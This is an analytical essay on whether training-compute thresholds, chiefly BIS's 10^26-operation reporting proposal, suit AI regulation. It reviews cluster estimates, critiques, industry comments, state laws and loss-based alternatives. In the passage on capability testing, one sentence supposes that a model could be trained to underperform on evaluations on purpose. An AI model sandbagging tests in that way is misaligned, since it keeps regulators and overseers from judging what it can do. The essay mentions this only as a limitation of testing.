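xAI brought its Memphis cluster online in September 2024, the same month that BIS published the proposal. At 16-bit precision, its 100,000 H100s fell about 1,100 chips short of the threshold, while at 8-bit the cluster had almost twice the threshold speed. Since 100,000 is a round number from the company's publicity, the real machine might have been on either side even at 16-bit. The network would not have exempted it, because each chip had a 400 Gbit/s connection and BIS's minimum was just over 300.

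This may help explain why the low end of BIS's estimate was zero. If BIS measured speed at 16-bit precision, it could reasonably have believed that no company had a large enough cluster yet. At 8-bit precision, the number would have been at least one, because xAI's cluster was large enough. By early 2025, xAI had expanded the site to about 200,000 chips, which put it over the threshold at either precision.

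The speed of the leading AI supercomputer doubled about every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Three more doublings since September 2024 would give a leading cluster of about 8 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, eight times the threshold. Companies' announced plans are in line with this. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have about 400,000 newer Nvidia chips in 2026, with roughly ten times the computing power of xAI's original cluster. Amazon has built a cluster for Anthropic from its own Trainium 2 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or two and a half times the threshold.

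The total number of clusters above the threshold is harder to estimate, but the world's stock of AI chips limits it. Epoch AI estimates that companies had deployed the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s by the end of 2025. A cluster needs at least about 101,000 H100s to cross the threshold at 16-bit precision, so these chips could have formed at most about 160 such clusters. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, which would raise the limit to about 360 by the end of 2026.

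The real number must be far lower, because many chips are in smaller clusters that run models for users, and the largest training clusters each contain several times the minimum number of chips needed to reach the threshold. If between a quarter and half of all chips are in clusters above the threshold, and these clusters average three times the threshold speed, there are now roughly 20 to 60 of them worldwide. Both assumptions are guesses, and measuring speed at 8-bit precision would put more clusters above the threshold.

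These clusters belong to far fewer companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had access to another 20 to 30 per cent at the end of 2025. These five American companies and three American cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, have probably each crossed at least one threshold. A few more cloud companies may have too, so BIS's upper limit of 15 could still be about right.

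The exact number would have depended partly on how BIS treated rented clusters. Amazon owns the machines it built for Anthropic and would have had to report them. Anthropic might have argued that renting a cluster is not "coming into possession" of it, and reported only its training runs.

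## Was computing power a sound trigger for reporting?

BIS needed a trigger that companies could check in advance, because its notices had to cover activities planned for the next six months. Training compute suits this well, since developers already have to estimate it to know how many chips to book. Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, so they could estimate a customer's total without seeing the model or its data.

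Compute also gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

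A high compute threshold spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. The Institute for Law & AI notes that only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, while more than 200 had when it wrote. A threshold of 10^23 would have covered many small organisations. At 10^26, a developer had to spend tens of millions of dollars on computing before it had to report to BIS.

Heim and Koessler therefore defend compute as a first filter. A regulator would use it to choose which models to examine, then test those models to decide what safeguards they need. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. They also argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are easy to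 meet. BIS's proposal fits this advice, because a company flagged by a false alarm would have had to do only some paperwork. By the same reasoning, BIS could have justified a lower threshold.

### Does more computing mean more risk?

The most detailed critique came from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were catching up with large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the best daily scores for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performed much worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion.

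The two models differ less in compute than in parameters. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, a ratio of about five. Llama still performed better with much less computing, but it was also newer, so the example mostly shows that developers were learning to train models more efficiently.

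Hooker's other examples are harder to answer. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, search the web or use other software, and none of this adds to its training compute. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Two models trained with the same number of operations also count equally under the threshold, even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Some specialised models are risky even with very little compute. The Institute for Law & AI describes how researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

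Hooker also doubted that anyone could say where to set a threshold. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but abilities often appear irregularly as models grow, and researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. The order named several dangers but linked none of them to 10^26 operations.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, cited Hooker in its comment to BIS. It supported collecting information about the AI industry, but wanted performance-based thresholds that would change as models improved. It noted that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, had already drafted guidelines that assess risk from a model's capabilities. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point in *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Jernite thought officials had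 chosen computing power as a measure in good faith, but that it was becoming obsolete as smaller models improved. The measure also ignored how many people use a model, which affects how much harm it can do.

Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, replied in the same story that compute was "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but called this a poor reason to do nothing.

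The Institute for Law & AI compares computing power with the alternative, which is to test a model's abilities. Such tests have no agreed standard, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. A developer might also train a model to score badly on purpose. It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. Above all, developers can only test a model once it exists, which is too late for a rule that requires them to report their plans.

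This is a convincing defence of using compute to trigger an early notice. BIS also seems to have asked about performance at the next stage. A comment on the rule by a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), mentions benchmark results among the things BIS's survey collected. So the evidence the Center for Data Innovation preferred would probably have reached the government, but only for models above the threshold.

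Missing a model that should be reported is worse than flagging one that need not be, because nobody takes a second look at a model that falls below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. BIS's proposal had no such clause, although the bureau could have used its existing survey powers to question a particular company.

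### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better data, training methods and model designs. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. After two years, a developer could reproduce it with:

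10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

Two years after a model is trained at the threshold, matching its ability would take less than 3 per cent as much computing. The cost falls even faster because chips improve too. At the prices Clark used in 2024, the first training run would have cost $69 million, and the later one would cost about $1 million if chips kept improving at their usual rate. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Older research cited by the Institute for Law & AI found gains equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months. At that rate, matching the first model after two years would still take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. On either estimate, a model with the same ability would no longer trigger a report.

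A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models over time, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Forecasts show the number of models above 10^26 rising from dozens to hundreds by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the best models and may pose no new danger, but their developers would still have to file reports, and BIS would have to read them.

Moving the threshold can solve one of these problems only by making the other worse. To keep covering the ability in the example, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years, when hundreds of organisations might be able to afford such a run. Covering only the largest runs, which have been growing about 4.6-fold a year, would require raising it over the same period to about 2.1 × 10^27, roughly 750 times the lower figure.

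Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the reports are for. If the government wants to know about every model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold as developers need less computing to produce such models. Heim and Koessler note that it could later raise the threshold again if these models turn out to be safe, or if society gets better at coping with them. If the government mainly wants early warning of unfamiliar abilities, it should raise the threshold as the most advanced models use more computing. The first developer to reach a new ability usually needs the most computing, and a report then gives officials some time to prepare before others can copy it. BIS's argument about the defence industry also favours raising the threshold in this way, since it was about which American companies could build the best models.

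Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* based its case on the claim that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier-advancing models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations is strong evidence that this link has weakened. Raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs would leave such models even further below it.

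Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and scrutinise the top 5 to 10 per cent. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median. Ranking models would prevent the share under scrutiny from growing, but it would make early notice very difficult, because a developer cannot know before training how its model will perform or what its competitors will release that year. The ranking would also fail to flag a dangerous ability once it had spread to average models.

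The White House expected the threshold to become outdated. Biden's order required the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", and BIS said in its proposal that it expected to do so, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 was defensible, since hardly any model had reached it by then. But the duty to update had no timetable and no test for when the number was wrong, and federal rulemaking is slow. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could let agencies change such thresholds first and take public comments afterwards.

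### The incentive to stay below the threshold

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that AI companies already had good reasons to use less computing power, and that regulation gave them another. Hooker cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Heim and Koessler reply that a developer that evades the threshold by using less compute with the same training method gets a less capable model, which is also less of a concern to the regulator. A developer that finds a better method can avoid this trade-off, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress. That description is fair, though a model that falls below the threshold because of such progress still goes unreported.

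BIS's rule would have given companies little extra incentive to use less compute. Using 10 per cent less on a $69 million training run already saves almost $7 million. Reporting would cost about $670,000 a year, even if it took ten times BIS's estimate of 333 hours and each hour cost $200. Few companies would make their best model worse to save that much. Secrecy might have mattered more to some of them, and the incentive would grow if lawmakers attached more expensive duties to the same threshold.

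### What companies and supporters told BIS

The main business groups that commented on the rule objected to reporting every quarter, not to the 10^26 threshold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports because engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast demand for computing would all have to contribute. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year, and 60 days to answer BIS's questions. SIIA also wanted fewer reports, and all three thought BIS had greatly underestimated the work involved. Their focus on the schedule is understandable, since the threshold would have affected few of their members and the schedule would have determined how much work those few had to do.

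CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to say how companies should count operations. Both recommended the principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as do Heim and Koessler. Hooker had raised the same problem, asking, for example, whether the count for a mixture-of-experts model should include all its experts or only the ones active when someone uses it. BIS's wording arguably settles that case, because the threshold applies to the operations in the training run, whichever experts perform them. Other cases were less clear, and CCIA found the definition of a training run so vague that it asked BIS to list exempt activities. BIS could have met these requests without changing the threshold.

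Some supporters of the rule wanted it to go further. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) endorsed quarterly reports and described their cost as minimal compared with that of building large models. It supported computing power only as an "interim and evolving threshold".

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worried in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports would miss sudden breakthroughs. It wanted BIS to be able to request reports at other times and to let company staff and outsiders report voluntarily. Chaudhry (2024), in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, likewise proposed a confidential channel for workers, along with a registry of chips to track large clusters. Voluntary reports could have alerted BIS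 to a worrying model at any level of compute, which would have partly made up for the models a compute threshold missed.

### Later rules that kept 10^26

BIS used the number again in January 2025, in its AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and models. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public and any closed model less powerful than the best public one. The second exemption would have dealt with the threshold's ageing by loosening the controls automatically as public models improved. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

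California's lawmakers had a similar argument about compute in 2024, when they passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. KSL reported that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model needed 10^26 operations to "cure cancer". His worry was reasonable for a bill that imposed safety duties, but it applies much less to BIS's proposal, which would have let such a project go ahead after a notice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

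A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which settles a question BIS had left open. Developers of frontier models must publish certain information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

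New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the same approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of over $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

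The revenue tests protect small companies from the heaviest duties as computing gets cheaper, but they don't address capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Judging by Anthropic's disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026 may not count as frontier models under California's law, although the company would still have legal duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

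The federal government's 2026 commitments apply to companies rather than to particular models. Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies in September, and Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. A company can take both steps without deciding which of its models are covered. The drawback is that a new developer has no obligations until it agrees to take part, however large its model.

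### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that accounts for efficiency. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. This would demand much more of them than BIS's reporting threshold, because a developer at the limit would have to stop and wait.

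Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next token. Better data or a better design lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. For this reason, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

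Loss also has weaknesses. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could push developers to put more effort into that stage. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is difficult to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text. They think limits on perplexity would be useful, but less so than other ways to slow AI development.

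Loss would also trigger reports later than computing power would. A developer can forecast loss from smaller runs but can measure it only once training is under way, while it can count its planned operations months earlier. A regulator would also need every developer to use the same test text. Loss would be more useful as a second trigger, for models that turn out to be much better than their compute suggested.
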